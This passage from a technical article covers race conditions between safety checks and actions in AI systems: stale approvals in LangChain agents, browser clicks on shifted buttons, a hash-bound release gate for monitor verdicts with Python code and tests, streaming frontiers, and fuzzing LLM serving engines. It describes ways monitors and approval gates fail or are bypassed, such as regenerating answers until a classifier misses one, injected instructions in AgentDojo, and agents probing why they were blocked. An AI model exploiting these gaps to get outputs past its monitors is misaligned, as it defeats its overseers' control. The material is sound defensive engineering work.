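Suppose the program looks up a refund of $40 on Monday and asks for approval. By Thursday, the refund due has risen to $60. When the reviewer approves $40, the reply reaches the right interrupt, but LangGraph runs the function again, which now looks up $60 and pays that.

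A developer can fix this by looking up the amount in an earlier step, so that LangGraph saves it before asking the reviewer. The program will then pay the approved $40. But that may also be wrong, since the customer is now owed $60, or another employee may have paid the refund on Tuesday. LangChain therefore recommends reading prices, stock levels and policies again after a long wait.

The program should compare the saved facts with the current ones and go ahead only if they match. Otherwise, it should show the reviewer the new facts and ask again. It should never silently replace one set of facts with the other.

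The developer must then decide which facts to compare. If the program compares only the amount, it won't detect that another employee has already paid the refund. If it compares the entire customer record, a new telephone number will cancel the approval. Reviewers who are asked too often may stop reading the requests, as Anthropic feared with Claude Code's permission prompts. A sensible list would include the facts shown to the reviewer and any others that would make the action wrong if they changed.

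#### A rejection that the program ignores

The rule that decides whether a call needs approval can also give two different results for one call. LangChain lets developers write a function that checks each call and pauses only those that need review. This function runs again when the reviewer replies. If it no longer flags the call for review, the program ignores the reply and runs the tool, even if the reviewer rejected the call.

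For example, a company might require approval for payments outside working hours. The agent proposes a payment at 11 p.m., and the reviewer rejects it at 9 the next morning. The function runs again, and because it is now within working hours, the payment goes through. In batched mode, LangChain raises an error if the answer changes for only some of the calls, but that check would not help with a single payment.

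LangChain tells developers to make the function always give the same answer for the same call. In this case, the function could use the time of the proposal instead of the current time. More generally, rechecking the rules should be able to stop an approved action but should never override a rejection.

### *Mind the Gap* and its three defences

In the Monday refund, the wait for approval creates a check-to-use gap, a delay between the check and the action. Lilienthal and Hong's *Mind the Gap* measured a shorter form of this gap, in which the agent itself does the checking. Of the 66 user tasks described earlier, which make up their benchmark, TOCTOU-Bench, 56 left room for a change between the check and the action.

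They then adapted three defences from computer security:

- Prompt rewriting changes the wording of the user's request so that the agent is less likely to plan a vulnerable sequence of calls. It reduced the share of vulnerable plans by 3%.
- State integrity monitoring watches the agent's tool calls for sequences in which a change could matter. Automatic detection reached an accuracy of at most 25%.
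- Tool fusing combines the call that checks something with the call that uses it. This shortened the time available for a change by 95%.

With all three defences, the share of executed trajectories (complete records of an agent's run) that contained the flaw fell by a third, from 12% to 8%. The starting figure is much lower than 56 out of 66 because a task may make a vulnerable sequence possible without every agent carrying it out.

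The results for the separate defences suggest that changing the tools is more effective than instructing the model. However, fusing works only for pairs of calls the developer thought to combine, and it shortens the gap between them but may not close it. If a combined tool reads a file and then writes to it in two separate operations, another program can still change the file in between.

These tests did not involve human approvals, which leave much longer gaps. A reviewer who answers after 16 hours leaves a gap more than 30,000 times as long as the 1.7-second average in the Slack tasks. A fused tool cannot include the reviewer, because a database or website cannot be kept unchanged overnight, but the program can still fuse its last check with the action.

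### Combining the last check with the action

Suppose the program reads the order again on Thursday and finds that the refund is still $40 and unpaid. A few milliseconds later, another employee starts the same refund. Both processes have checked the order, so both may pay the refund. Reading the order more often would make this less likely but could not rule it out.

A database can check and change a record in one operation:

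```sql
UPDATE orders
SET status = 'refund_started'
WHERE id = 123
  AND status = 'paid'
  AND refund_due = 40;
```

If the order still matches all the conditions, the database changes its status and reports that it updated one row. The program can then send the payment. If another process has already started the refund, the database updates no rows, and the program must not pay. If two processes run this command at almost the same moment, only one will succeed, provided that every process that issues refunds uses it.

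The command checks only the facts listed in its conditions, so it would not detect, for example, that the customer's account had been closed. It also covers only the company's database, while the payment takes place at another company. If the payment fails, the order will keep the status "refund_started" until someone checks what happened. Many actions have no such command. Email services, for example, don't usually let a sender make a message conditional on a document elsewhere being unchanged.

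### Web pages that change before the click

The browser agents mentioned earlier have the same gap, and they act on pages that they do not control.

Suppose an agent sees a "Keep plan" button and decides to click it, at a point 300 pixels from the top of the page. A reviewer approves the click. Before the agent acts, a banner loads and pushes everything down by 60 pixels, which moves the "Cancel plan" button from above that point onto it. The agent clicks in the approved place and cancels the customer's plan.

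Checking the exact arguments would not catch this, because the coordinates have not changed. The approval should name the button, the page and the expected result. Just before acting, the program can find the "Keep plan" button again and check that the text around it still matches what the reviewer saw. If the button is missing or the text has changed, the program should stop and ask for approval again.

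The page could still change between that check and the click. A developer can shorten the gap by having one short script inside the page find the button, check it and click it. The page's other scripts normally have to wait until this one finishes, so they cannot move the button halfway through. But the website's server may have changed the plan's price since the page loaded. The agent would then click the right button, with the right text around it, and the customer would pay a price that the reviewer never saw. Only the website can prevent this, by refusing the request if the price differs from the one on the page.

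## A gate that releases an output only on its own verdict

A gate can prevent all four kinds of mismatch if it keeps a fixed copy of each output, waits until every required monitor has approved that copy, and then releases only that copy. Most of the gate's parts come from older work on access control, shared locks and event streams.

### Conditions for release

The gate should release an output only if its "allow" verdicts meet five conditions:

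| Condition | Mismatch it prevents | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| The verdict names this request, turn and attempt | wrong request, wrong version | B's "allow" releases A |
| It covers the whole span | wrong part of the output | a verdict on tokens 1 to 200 releases token 220 |
| It matches the exact content | wrong action, wrong version | approval to cancel order 123 cancels order 124 |
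| It uses the policy version in force | wrong version | text passes under last month's rules |
| Every required monitor has given one | none, but it stops a missing verdict from counting as approval | lyrics pass the hate check before the copyright check finishes |

A gate needs an identifier as well as a check of the content, because the content alone does not show which request it answers. Two users might both receive the reply "Yes" when one asked about the weather and the other about mixing two medicines.

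### The gate in code

In the program below, each output is a dictionary with its request, turn, attempt, span and content. The functions `current_policy`, `send_to` and `release` stand for the rest of the system.

```python
import hashlib, json, secrets

REQUIRED = {"harm", "copyright"}
pending = {}       # outputs waiting for verdicts
latest = {}        # newest attempt for each turn

def fingerprint(text):
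    return hashlib.sha256(text.encode("utf-8")).hexdigest()

def submit(output):
    turn = (output["request"], output["turn"])
    latest[turn] = max(latest.get(turn, 0), output["attempt"])
    key = secrets.token_hex(16)
    frozen = json.dumps(
        {**output, "id": key, "policy": current_policy()},
        sort_keys=True)
    pending[key] = {"frozen": frozen, "allowed": set()}
    for monitor in REQUIRED:
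        send_to(monitor, frozen)
    return key

def on_verdict(monitor, key, ref, label):
    entry = pending.get(key)
    if entry is None or ref != fingerprint(entry["frozen"]):
        return                        # no match, so no effect
    if label != "allow":
        del pending[key]              # withhold
        return
    entry["allowed"].add(monitor)
    if entry["allowed"] >= REQUIRED:
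        del pending[key]
        o = json.loads(entry["frozen"])
        newest = latest[(o["request"], o["turn"])]
        if o["policy"] == current_policy() and o["attempt"] == newest:
            release(o)

def on_timeout(key):
    pending.pop(key, None)            # withhold
```

`submit` combines the output, a random identifier and the current policy version into one string. Python strings cannot change, so later edits to the original output do not affect this copy. Each monitor judges the string it receives, computes a hash from it, and returns that hash with its label. The gate compares the returned hash with the hash of its own copy. The monitor computes the hash itself because, if it merely returned one sent by the gate, a match would show that the reply belonged to the request, but not that the text had arrived intact.

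Sorting the keys helps give the record a canonical form, in which the same data always produces the same text. Without sorting, a component that rebuilt the record might list a payment's amount before its recipient and get a different hash for the same payment.

The gate withholds an output if its label is anything other than "allow". If a monitor labels an output for redaction, the edited text is a new output, and the program has to submit it for its own verdict.

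The model can keep generating while an output waits, because the gate blocks only the release. *Towards Runtime Adaptation of Actor Systems* (2017) describes a similar hybrid for older software, in which chosen parts of a system wait for the monitor while the rest keeps running. Cassar and Francalanza note that a system waiting for its monitor can still be corrected in time.

*SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) describes a gate of this kind for agents. A trusted gateway puts each proposed action in a canonical form that includes the caller, the session, the recipient and the version of any document involved. It then computes a keyed hash of that form, which nobody can calculate without a secret key, and a policy engine ties its decision to the hash. A separate executor, the only component that can reach outside services, recomputes the hash before it acts.

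Ma and Schmid tested the executor with 25 forged, altered, expired or reused approvals and four valid ones. It rejected all 25 and accepted the four valid ones. In a separate payment test, someone changed the amount from $100 to $10,000 after approval. The executor rejected the payment, but the same payment went through when the protection was turned off.

#### Who supplies the identifiers

The gate should generate the identifiers and version numbers itself, because a language model may copy them wrongly. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* with agents that propose changes to a database. Each record has a version number, and the database accepts a change only if the number in the proposal is still current.

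Suppose the agent reads version 17 of a record, and someone then revokes permission for the change, which raises the version number to 18. If the agent mistakenly writes 18 in its proposal, the database accepts the forbidden change. When the models supplied the version numbers, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe changes. One small model, Phi-4-mini, wrote a different number from the one it had seen in 43.7% of its proposals. When the program recorded the number instead, there were no unsafe changes in the same test.

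#### What the hash must include

The hash covers the exact characters of a text output. If the output is an action, the hash must also cover anything that could change the action's effect. For example, the same patch (a list of edits to a program's files) can do different things to different versions of the program, so the hash must also cover the version.

*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) ties each approval to both the text of the patch and the expected change in the files. The approval also names the starting version of the program, the account in use and the policy version. If an attacker reuses an approved patch on another project, the approval no longer matches and the gate rejects the patch.

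The tool's code can change too, as in the earlier case of a delete function that stopped using the trash. *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) recommends hashing the tool's code together with its libraries, so that any update cancels the old approval. This works only for code the company can read.

### Retries and repeated verdicts

If a monitor does not respond, the gate can send it the same frozen string again. Either reply is valid because both checks concern the same record. If both replies arrive, the second changes nothing, because `allowed` is a set of monitor names, which holds each name only once. A gate that only counted approvals could count two from the harm monitor as one from each monitor.

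The two checks may also disagree, for example because of the rounding differences described earlier. If "block" arrives first, the gate removes the output, and a later "allow" has no effect. If "allow" arrives first and completes the set, the gate releases the output, and the "block" is then a late verdict, which the application should log before dealing with the released text.

### Regenerated answers

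When a model writes a new answer after an error or a block, the program submits it with a new attempt number and a new identifier. If an "allow" for attempt 1 arrives later, it matches attempt 1's record, but the comparison with `latest` stops the release.

This comparison can fail when several servers handle the same conversation. Suppose server 1 approves attempt 1 and then freezes for three seconds just before sending it. The system treats server 1 as crashed, so server 2 generates, checks and sends attempt 2. When server 1 resumes, it has already done its comparison, so it also sends attempt 1. If the attempts are payments, the company may pay twice.

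Engineers solve the same problem for shared locks with fencing tokens, which are numbers that rise each time a program acquires the lock. In an example from Hazelcast, which makes software for sharing data between servers, one program acquires a lock with token 1, pauses and loses the lock. Another program then acquires it with token 2 and writes to the shared storage. When the first program resumes and tries to write, the storage rejects token 1 because it has already received token 2. Hazelcast refers readers to *How to do distributed locking* (Kleppmann, 2016) for more on the idea.

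The attempt number can serve as the token if the system receiving the output stores the highest number it has accepted and rejects any lower one. The payment service or chat client has to make this check, since a paused server has no record of what happened during the pause.

Regeneration also gives the monitor more chances to make a mistake. Suppose a monitor misses 5% of harmful answers, and a model keeps writing harmful answers to the same request. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least one of ten attempts passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, even though every verdict is applied to the right attempt. The application should therefore limit the number of attempts and refuse the request when it reaches that limit.

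### Timeouts and failing closed

After a timeout, the gate removes the output from `pending`. A verdict that arrives later matches no entry and has no effect, even if it is "allow". The application can then show an error message or submit the output again.

This follows the principle of fail-safe defaults, which Saltzer and Schroeder named in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). A system should refuse access unless it finds a reason to grant it. They argued that mistakes in such a system usually block something legitimate, so people notice them quickly, while mistakes in a system that grants access by default let things through and may go unnoticed.

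The difference can come down to how a programmer writes one comparison. Python and many other languages have a special value called NaN, "not a number", which is never greater than, less than or equal to an ordinary number:

```python
amount = float("nan")

if amount > 100:          # False, so nothing blocks the payment
    block()

if not amount <= 100:     # True, so the payment is blocked
    block()
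```

*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) describes a gate for agents' tool calls and includes a test in which the gate must refuse a NaN payment. *KAIJU* (2026) applies the same default to a gate that asks an outside service for permission, denying the action if the gate cannot reach the service.

The gate also has to combine verdicts while some are missing. *Runtime Verification over Out-of-order Streams* (Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu, 2019) studies monitors that receive reports late, out of order or not at all. These monitors use three values: true, false and unknown. If a rule requires several conditions, one false condition makes the result false, even if others are unknown. If no condition is false but at least one is unknown, the result is unknown. Filling in an unknown value later never reverses a result that was already true or false.

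The gate blocks an output as soon as one monitor returns "block", but releases it only when every required monitor has returned "allow". It does not need to put the verdicts in order first. Basin and colleagues point out that sorting late messages before processing them can delay the report of a violation that a monitor could already detect.

### Why the gate releases no unmatched output

The gate guarantees that whenever it releases a record, every required monitor has allowed that exact record under the policy version in force. This depends on five assumptions:

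- Outputs can leave the system only through `release`.
- Each monitor judges the whole string that it hashes, under the policy version named in it.
- No other program can send a verdict in a monitor's name.
- Two different records never have the same hash.
- The program handles one verdict at a time, and the policy and latest attempt stay the same between the final comparison and the release.

The gate releases a record *o* only after every required monitor has judged *o*'s frozen string and allowed it. The code calls `release` only when the names of all required monitors are in *o*'s `allowed` set. A monitor's name enters that set only if the monitor returns "allow" with the hash of *o*'s frozen string. The monitor computes that hash from the string it judged, and different strings have different hashes, so it must have judged *o*'s string.

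The string contains the request, turn, attempt, span, content and policy version, so the verdict matches *o* in all six fields. The final comparison confirms that the policy version is still current. The gate then releases the same frozen string. It therefore cannot release an output on another output's verdict.

The assumption about hashes is very safe. SHA-256 has 2²⁵⁶ possible values, so the approximation used earlier for vLLM's suffixes gives a chance of about 4 × 10⁻⁵⁴ that any two of a trillion records collide. Ma and Schmid prove a similar result for an attacker who controls the agent completely. The attacker's chance of getting an unapproved action past the executor is at most the chance of forging an approval's authentication code plus the chance of a hash collision.

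#### Assumptions that may fail

The assumption that nothing bypasses `release` is harder to satisfy. Saltzer and Schroeder called this principle complete mediation, which requires the system to check every access to every object and reliably identify where each request comes from. This is why no other program may send a verdict in a monitor's name. According to *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, the default setups of LangChain, LlamaIndex and Stripe's toolkit for agents leave this check to the developer. The shell command described earlier, which bypasses a guardrail on `delete_file`, breaks the assumption.

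A monitor may also hash the right string but return a verdict on different text. Its code could read the score from another request's batch row, or give the classifier only the first 50 tokens, and the hash would still match. The proof covers the path between the gate and the monitor, but the monitor's developers have to make sure that the classifier reads the right text.

Cached verdicts need similar care. Saltzer and Schroeder advised engineers to be skeptical of proposals to save time by remembering the result of an earlier check. If permissions change, the system must update every remembered result. The program above never reuses a verdict, because each record has a new identifier. To reuse verdicts, a company would have to leave out the identifier but keep the policy version and any context that affects the output's meaning.

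### Releasing a stream up to the lowest frontier

A streamed answer has no final content to freeze until the model finishes writing, so each monitor can instead report how far it has checked. The gate then releases only the text that every required monitor has checked.

Suppose three monitors check an answer for self-harm, hate and copied text. Frontiers count characters from the beginning, so 390 means that the monitor has cleared the first 390 characters:

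| Event | Self-harm | Hate | Copied text | Lowest | Characters released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier reports | 350 | 350 | 350 | 350 | first 350 |
| New reports from all three | 480 | 512 | 390 | 390 | next 40 |
| Copied-text monitor reports 520 | 480 | 512 | 520 | 480 | next 90 |
| Self-harm monitor reports 530 | 530 | 512 | 520 | 512 | next 32 |

If the gate had used the highest frontier after the new reports, it would have released 122 characters that the copied-text monitor had not cleared. It would also have released them if it had used the number in the most recent report and the report of 512 had arrived last.

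Each report also needs to show which text it covers, because character 390 may be different after an edit or in another attempt. The monitor can send a hash of everything up to its frontier:

```python
frontier = {"self-harm": 0, "hate": 0, "copied text": 0}
text = ""                 # the program only adds to the end
released = 0

def on_report(monitor, position, ref):
    global released
    if monitor not in frontier or position > len(text):
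        return
    if ref != fingerprint(text[:position]):
        return
    frontier[monitor] = max(frontier[monitor], position)
    safe = min(frontier.values())
    if safe > released:
        release(text[released:safe])
        released = safe
```

Each stream needs its own variables, and each report must also name the stream, attempt and policy version. `max` prevents an old report from moving a frontier back. If any monitor sends "block", the gate stops the stream and ignores later reports.

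If the policy changes while an answer is streaming, the company must decide whether to let the stream finish. Saltzer and Schroeder discuss the same problem in the case of a person who loses permission to read a file while using it. Ending access immediately may disrupt the person's work, but letting them finish may expose sensitive data. For most safety rules, the gate can pause the stream, set all the frontiers to 0, and check the answer again under the new policy.

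### Watermarks in stream processing

Engineers who process large streams of events use a closely related method. *Watermarks in Stream Processing Systems* (Akidau, Begoli and colleagues, 2021) describes a program that must choose the winner of an online auction. The program cannot close the auction just because it has received a bid made after the deadline, since bids made before the deadline may still be on their way.

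A watermark is a time up to which every event has arrived, and it can only move forward. When a component receives several streams, it uses the lowest of their watermarks, just as the gate uses the lowest frontier. The program can choose the winner once the watermark passes the auction's deadline.

This method has a drawback for safety gates too, because one slow monitor delays all the text. If the copied-text monitor stops at 390, the user receives nothing more, even if the other monitors have finished. Akidau and colleagues note that a slow input can similarly delay later calculations that do not depend on it. The gate should end the answer with an error if a monitor makes no progress within a set time.

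The gate must also recover safely from a crash. In Apache Flink, one of the two systems that Akidau and colleagues compare, a restarted component sets its watermark to a low value and waits for new reports from every input. A safety gate can likewise set all frontiers to 0, but it should keep `released` in permanent storage so that it doesn't send the beginning of the answer twice.

### Monitors that need later text

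A monitor may be unable to clear a character it has already read, because the next words could make that character part of a violation. Its frontier must then stay behind the point it has read up to.

Suppose the copied-text monitor flags any copied passage of at least 100 characters. In the earlier example, it reported 390, but it had read 489 characters without finding a copy. A passage that begins after the first 390 characters would so far have only 99 characters, so one more could complete it. In general, a monitor that looks for passages of length *L* and has read *n* characters can clear:

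frontier = *n* − *L* + 1

Here that is 489 − 100 + 1 = 390. If the monitor had reported 489, the lowest frontier would have been the self-harm monitor's 480, and the gate would have released another 90 characters. If the next character completed a copied passage, the user would already have received 90 of its 100 characters.

NeMo Guardrails has this weakness with its default settings when it checks each chunk before release. The monitor rereads 50 earlier tokens, but the gate has already released them. Holding back the last 50 tokens of each chunk would fix this for threats of up to 51 tokens. After checking tokens 1 to 200, the gate would release only 1 to 150. The next check would then cover all of a threat in tokens 180 to 220 before the user received any of it. At 50 tokens per second, tokens 151 to 200 would reach the user about four seconds later.

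Google's Cloud Dataflow, the other system in Akidau and colleagues' comparison, uses watermark holds for a similar purpose. A component that still needs an old event stores the event's time as a hold, and the watermark cannot pass that time until the component removes the hold.

The formula requires knowing how much later text the monitor needs. Later text can change the meaning of a sentence at any distance. For example, the last line of a story may reveal that the instructions in it are real. To rule this out, a monitor would have to keep its frontier at 0 until the answer ended, and the user would lose the benefit of streaming.

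Most monitors therefore have to guess when later text is unlikely to matter. Akidau and colleagues describe watermarks that rely on such guesses, and call events that arrive behind them "late data". They found that, in practice, fixed delays are too long when the system runs well and too short when it has problems. A safety monitor could instead adapt its delay, for example by holding back a whole sentence when its score starts to rise.

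When the answer ends, there is no more text to wait for, so each monitor should move its frontier to the final character or block. Otherwise the last part of the answer would stay unreleased, like the 65 characters that Azure's `check_offset` never reached in Microsoft's sample.

### When the monitor sees the wrong context

A matching hash of the output does not show that the monitor received the right conversation. Suppose a user asks whether they can take two medicines together, and the model replies "Yes, that's fine." If a fault sends the monitor that reply with another user's question about having tea with breakfast, the monitor will reasonably allow it, and a hash of the reply alone will still match.

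In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) run the guardrail inside a protected area of a computer's hardware, which signs a statement of what program ran there. The statement can include a hash of the user's message and the reply together, or of the reply alone if the link to the message does not matter. The researchers altered the reply afterward in 100 tests, and verification detected every change.

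For most safety checks, the link to the message does matter, so the frozen record should include the context the monitor needs, including any earlier messages. The gate should take this context from the conversation as it was when the model wrote the reply. Otherwise, a new message from the user would change the hash during the check.

The signed statement also supports the assumption that the monitor ran on the record it hashed. Signing added about 100 ms per reply, and running inside the protected area made generation and checking 25% to 38% slower. These delays may be worthwhile when users do not trust the company that runs the agent. A company that runs both the gate and the monitor could log the hashes instead.

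### When strict matching blocks harmless outputs

Failing closed means a broken monitor blocks harmless text. Suppose a service has three required monitors, and each answers in time for 99% of outputs. If their failures are independent, all three answer in time for 0.99³, or about 97%, of outputs. Out of 10,000 outputs, the gate would withhold about 297 because of missing verdicts. If 2% of outputs are harmful, about 291 of those 297 would be harmless.

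One retry for each missing verdict would reduce the 297 to about three, again assuming independent failures. If all three monitors run on one server and it fails, retries will not help and the whole service will stop. A company can keep spare monitors on other servers, or require fewer monitors for outputs that can do little damage. The set of required monitors should depend on what the output could do and should not shrink when a monitor is down.

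Fast checks make the wait easier to accept. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes the Open Agent Passport, a system that checks every tool call before it runs and fails closed. The system took a median of 53 ms per decision, but it applies written rules rather than detecting harmful content.

A new policy version also affects harmless outputs. If a service submits 100 outputs per second and each check takes 0.3 seconds, about 30 outputs are waiting when the version changes. Resubmitting them would delay each by another 0.3 seconds, which is better than rejecting them.

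Zheng and colleagues measured the cost of strict matching for agents that change database records. In 1,600 cases, something had changed since the agent read the database, but the proposed action was still safe. They compared three rules for deciding whether to let it through:

| The gate blocks the action if | Safe actions blocked | Actions completed safely across all tests |
|---|---|---|
| anything in the system has changed | 100% | 29.0% |
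| the record's version has changed | 80% | 38.1% |
| the conditions for a safe action no longer hold | 0% | 74.4% |

The last rule looks best, but it depends on a complete list of conditions. Zheng and colleagues also tested it on five hazards that were not on the list, and it missed all five. For database records, the gate can often check the conditions directly. For text, nobody can list everything that might make an edited answer unsafe, so the gate should require an exact match and send any edited version back to the monitor.

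A system's usefulness also depends on what happens after a block. In a test with 50 tasks, Ma and Schmid's agent completed 70% when it received no help after a refusal and 86% when it received fixed hints, such as saving a draft and asking for permission. No attacks succeeded in either version. The more cautious design in *KAIJU* returns only a general error, because an agent that learns why the gate blocked it could try to get around the rule. Fixed hints are a reasonable compromise if they suggest a safe next step without revealing the rule.

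### When the right verdict is wrong

Matching each verdict to the right output does not make the monitor more accurate. In Jin and colleagues' experiment, the safety classifier Llama Guard 3 caught only 54% of unsafe text. At that rate, if 200 of 10,000 outputs were harmful, about 92 would go out with correctly matched "allow" verdicts. Misattributing 1% of an accurate monitor's verdicts would release about two harmful outputs, as calculated earlier. A company with a classifier this weak may prevent more harm by improving it than by fixing a rare matching fault. However, the gate takes little code, and without it a system can release harmful text even if its classifier is perfect.

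The policy can also allow the wrong action. Ma and Schmid tested *SecureClaw* on 629 attacks from AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides malicious instructions in material an agent reads. Four attacks succeeded. Three involved the wrong person or account, or missing context, and one changed the wrong item in a workspace. In all four, the executor ran exactly what the policy had approved, so stopping them would need more specific rules.

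An approval can also become wrong while it waits. In *Approved Too Late*, Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026) replayed decisions from five simulated systems that adjust themselves, such as a network that changes its own settings. Of the approvals that were correct when given, between 3.4% and 24.7% were no longer correct eight steps later, depending on the system.

Their solution gives each approval a time limit based on how close the system is to breaking a rule:

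time limit = distance from the limit ÷ recent change per step

For example, the network must keep its packet loss, the share of data that fails to arrive, at or below 10%. If the loss is 6% and has recently changed by one percentage point per step, an approval lasts four steps. The gate would reject an approval that was eight steps old and use a safe fallback. In a test of this method, only 0% to 1.8% of the approvals the gate accepted had become wrong. A fixed rule gave the approvals, so these figures exclude mistakes by a language-model monitor.

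Finished text does not change while it waits, so its verdict does not need such a short limit. For actions, the gate can add an expiry time to the frozen record and check it just before release. The formula relies on recent changes to predict the next ones, so a sudden failure can still make an approval wrong before it expires. The gate should therefore also recheck any outside facts the action depends on.

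## Testing for misattributed verdicts

A simple test of a safety monitor sends one output, waits for the verdict and compares it with the correct label. This can reveal classifier errors and some wrong offsets, but it cannot reveal swapped verdicts, because a swap needs at least two outputs in progress. With only one, the reply queue holds one reply, nothing else writes to the shared variable, and the classifier's batch has one row. Testing 10,000 outputs this way has the same limitation, because only one is in progress at a time.

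### A paired test with known labels

A better test submits many outputs with known labels together and returns the verdicts in a random order. The program below does this for the gate described in the previous section. It replaces the monitors with stand-ins that read the correct label from the text, so any mistake must come from the gate.

```python
import json, random

messages, released = [], []

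def current_policy():
    return 1

def send_to(monitor, frozen):
    messages.append((monitor, frozen))

def release(output):
    released.append(output)

def trial(seed):
    rng = random.Random(seed)
    for store in (pending, latest, messages, released):
        store.clear()

    for request in range(20):
        for attempt in range(1, rng.randint(1, 2) + 1):
            label = "block" if (request + attempt) % 2 else "allow"
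            key = submit({"request": request, "turn": 1,
                          "attempt": attempt, "span": "all",
                          "content": f"{request}/{attempt} {label}"})
            if rng.random() < 0.1:
                on_timeout(key)               # cancel some checks

    replies = [m for m in sorted(messages)
               for _ in range(rng.choice([0, 1, 1, 2]))]
    rng.shuffle(replies)
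    for monitor, frozen in replies:
        o = json.loads(frozen)
        label = o["content"].split()[-1]
        on_verdict(monitor, o["id"], fingerprint(frozen), label)

    for o in released:
        assert o["content"].endswith("allow")
        assert o["attempt"] == latest[(o["request"], o["turn"])]
```

Some verdicts never arrive, some arrive twice, and some belong to checks that the program has cancelled. About half of the requests have a second attempt with the opposite label, so a verdict applied to the wrong attempt shows up as a wrong release. If a trial fails, an engineer can reproduce the order by rerunning the same seed.

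A gate that releases nothing would pass both assertions, so the test should also check that the gate released every current "allow" output whose verdicts all arrived and whose check was not cancelled. This also catches harmless outputs that the gate blocked because of another output's verdict.

A test that only counts blocks can miss misattributed verdicts. Suppose a test has ten harmful and ten harmless outputs, and the gate matches verdicts to outputs by order of arrival. If that order is random, each harmful output has an even chance of receiving an "allow", so on average about five of the ten are released. The gate still makes exactly ten blocks and ten releases. Checking each output against its label would almost certainly expose the fault in a single trial, since only 1 in 184,756 arrangements of the verdicts gives every output the right result.

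The proportion of harmful outputs in the test also affects how many swapped verdicts it catches. If 2% are harmful, as in the earlier estimate, only about 4% of swaps between unrelated outputs give a wrong result. If half are harmful, about half of swaps do. To catch the rest, the test can number the verdicts and make the gate record which one it used for each release, so that even a swap between two harmless outputs is visible.

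The stand-in monitors cannot reveal faults inside the real classifier, such as a score read from the wrong batch row. To find those faults, engineers can use the comparison described earlier, scoring each text alone and then in a batch while requests join, leave and change rows. The texts should vary in length and include emoji, or the test may miss errors in padding and offsets.

### Widening a race with a delay

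Tests with random timing rarely hit a gap that lasts only a millisecond, so engineers can lengthen a suspected gap by adding a delay to the code.

In pull request 15326, hidva used a 13-second sleep to test vLLM's cancellation race. The sleep lengthened the time between the frontend deleting its record of a request and the engine receiving the cancellation, which left plenty of time to send a second request with the same identifier.

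Suppose a client cancels a request and sends it again at a random moment in the next minute. The new request falls inside the gap once in 60,000 attempts if the gap lasts 1 ms, and in about 22% of attempts if it lasts 13 seconds.

The delay shows that the bad order is possible, but not how often it happens in normal use. It can also cause timeouts, so engineers should check that the failure comes from the race and not from the delay. Once they understand the race, they can test the rule that the code should follow. In hidva's repair, the rule was that the frontend had to keep its record of a request for at least as long as the engine did. A test can check this at every step, without waiting for two identifiers to collide.

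Adding delays to a program also helped to explain the blackout that cut off electricity to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada in August 2003. An alarm system at an Ohio power company had failed silently, so its operators did not know their information was outdated. According to The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004), two processes had written to the same data at once, within a window of milliseconds. Engineers at GE Energy, which made the system, reproduced the failure only after they deliberately slowed the program. They found the bug about eight weeks after the blackout.

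A test can also call the program's functions directly in the suspected order. AbhiOnGithub did this in vLLM pull request 37164, *Fix TOCTOU race in KV block allocator causing prefix-cache block theft*. In the test, request A finds a saved block of intermediate results but does not yet reserve it. Request B then takes the block for its own data, and A still uses it. The proposed fix reserves the block as soon as A finds it.

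A test that forces an order may force one that the real program never produces. In the simplified loop that AbhiOnGithub quotes, vLLM finishes both steps for A before it starts on B. The test shows that the functions are unsafe in the forced order, but not whether the scheduler can call them in that order. The pull request was still open in May 2026.

### GRIEF

All these tests start from a suspected fault. A fuzzer looks for unknown faults by generating many inputs and keeping those that cause unusual behavior. *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduced GRIEF, a fuzzer for the engines that run language models.

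GRIEF takes a timed trace as input, whereas most fuzzers change the content of a single input. The trace is a list of events such as "send request 1 at 0 ms, send request 2 at 3 ms, cancel request 1 at 5 ms". Each request has an identifier that later events can use to cancel it, and a separate label for its prompt. The fuzzer can therefore send the same prompt at different times and alongside different requests, then compare the answers.

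GRIEF changes traces in three ways:

- **Timing mutations** move events earlier or later, which changes which requests share a batch.
- **Event mutations** add, remove or alter events, including cancellations and lost connections.
- **Splicing** joins parts of several traces. It can, for example, join a part that fills the engine's cache to a part that puts the cache under pressure.

While a trace runs, GRIEF checks for crashes, long delays and changed answers. It also uses measurements such as latency and cache use to choose which traces to change next.

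#### Telling a fault from rounding

An answer can change without a fault, because rounding may tip the balance between two almost equally likely tokens. GRIEF therefore replays a suspicious trace under controlled conditions, with the model always choosing its most likely token. It finds the first position where the two answers differ and compares the log-probabilities (logarithms of the probabilities) that the replay gives to the two tokens:

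Δ = log-probability of the replay's token − log-probability of the original token

GRIEF treats the difference as harmless if the original token is among the replay's top candidates and Δ is below a set tolerance. Otherwise, it treats the difference as a real fault.

Suppose the tolerance is 0.1. If the replay gives its own token a probability of 50% and the original token 49%, Δ is about 0.02, so GRIEF ignores the difference. If the probabilities are 99% and 0.1%, Δ is about 6.9, and rounding is unlikely to explain the difference.

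For some faults, GRIEF also examines the engine's record of its cache, which may show that two requests wrongly shared a block. GRIEF reports such a finding only if it appears in at least two-thirds of the repeated runs.

#### What the campaigns found

Zhao and colleagues ran GRIEF for eight hours on each of two engines, vLLM and SGLang, using a small model with half a billion parameters. They report 15 potential vulnerabilities. Developers confirmed 10, and two received entries in the CVE catalogue of software vulnerabilities. The paper's summary table, however, adds up to 13:

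| Type of fault | vLLM | SGLang | Total | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted or shared state | 5 | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| Severe slowdown | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Crash or stalled server | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

None of the three faults studied in detail needed a malformed request. One was a crash in SGLang that occurred when requests for several versions of a model arrived together under heavy load. GRIEF found it in about two minutes, and replaying the saved trace of 53 events crashed a fresh server in about ten seconds.

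In the slowdown, one client repeatedly sent a single valid but resource-intensive type of request to vLLM. Before this began, the other clients usually waited about 12 ms for the first token. During the next 47 minutes, the server reported no errors, but only 16 of the other clients' requests received any tokens, and those typically waited 18.8 seconds for the first one.

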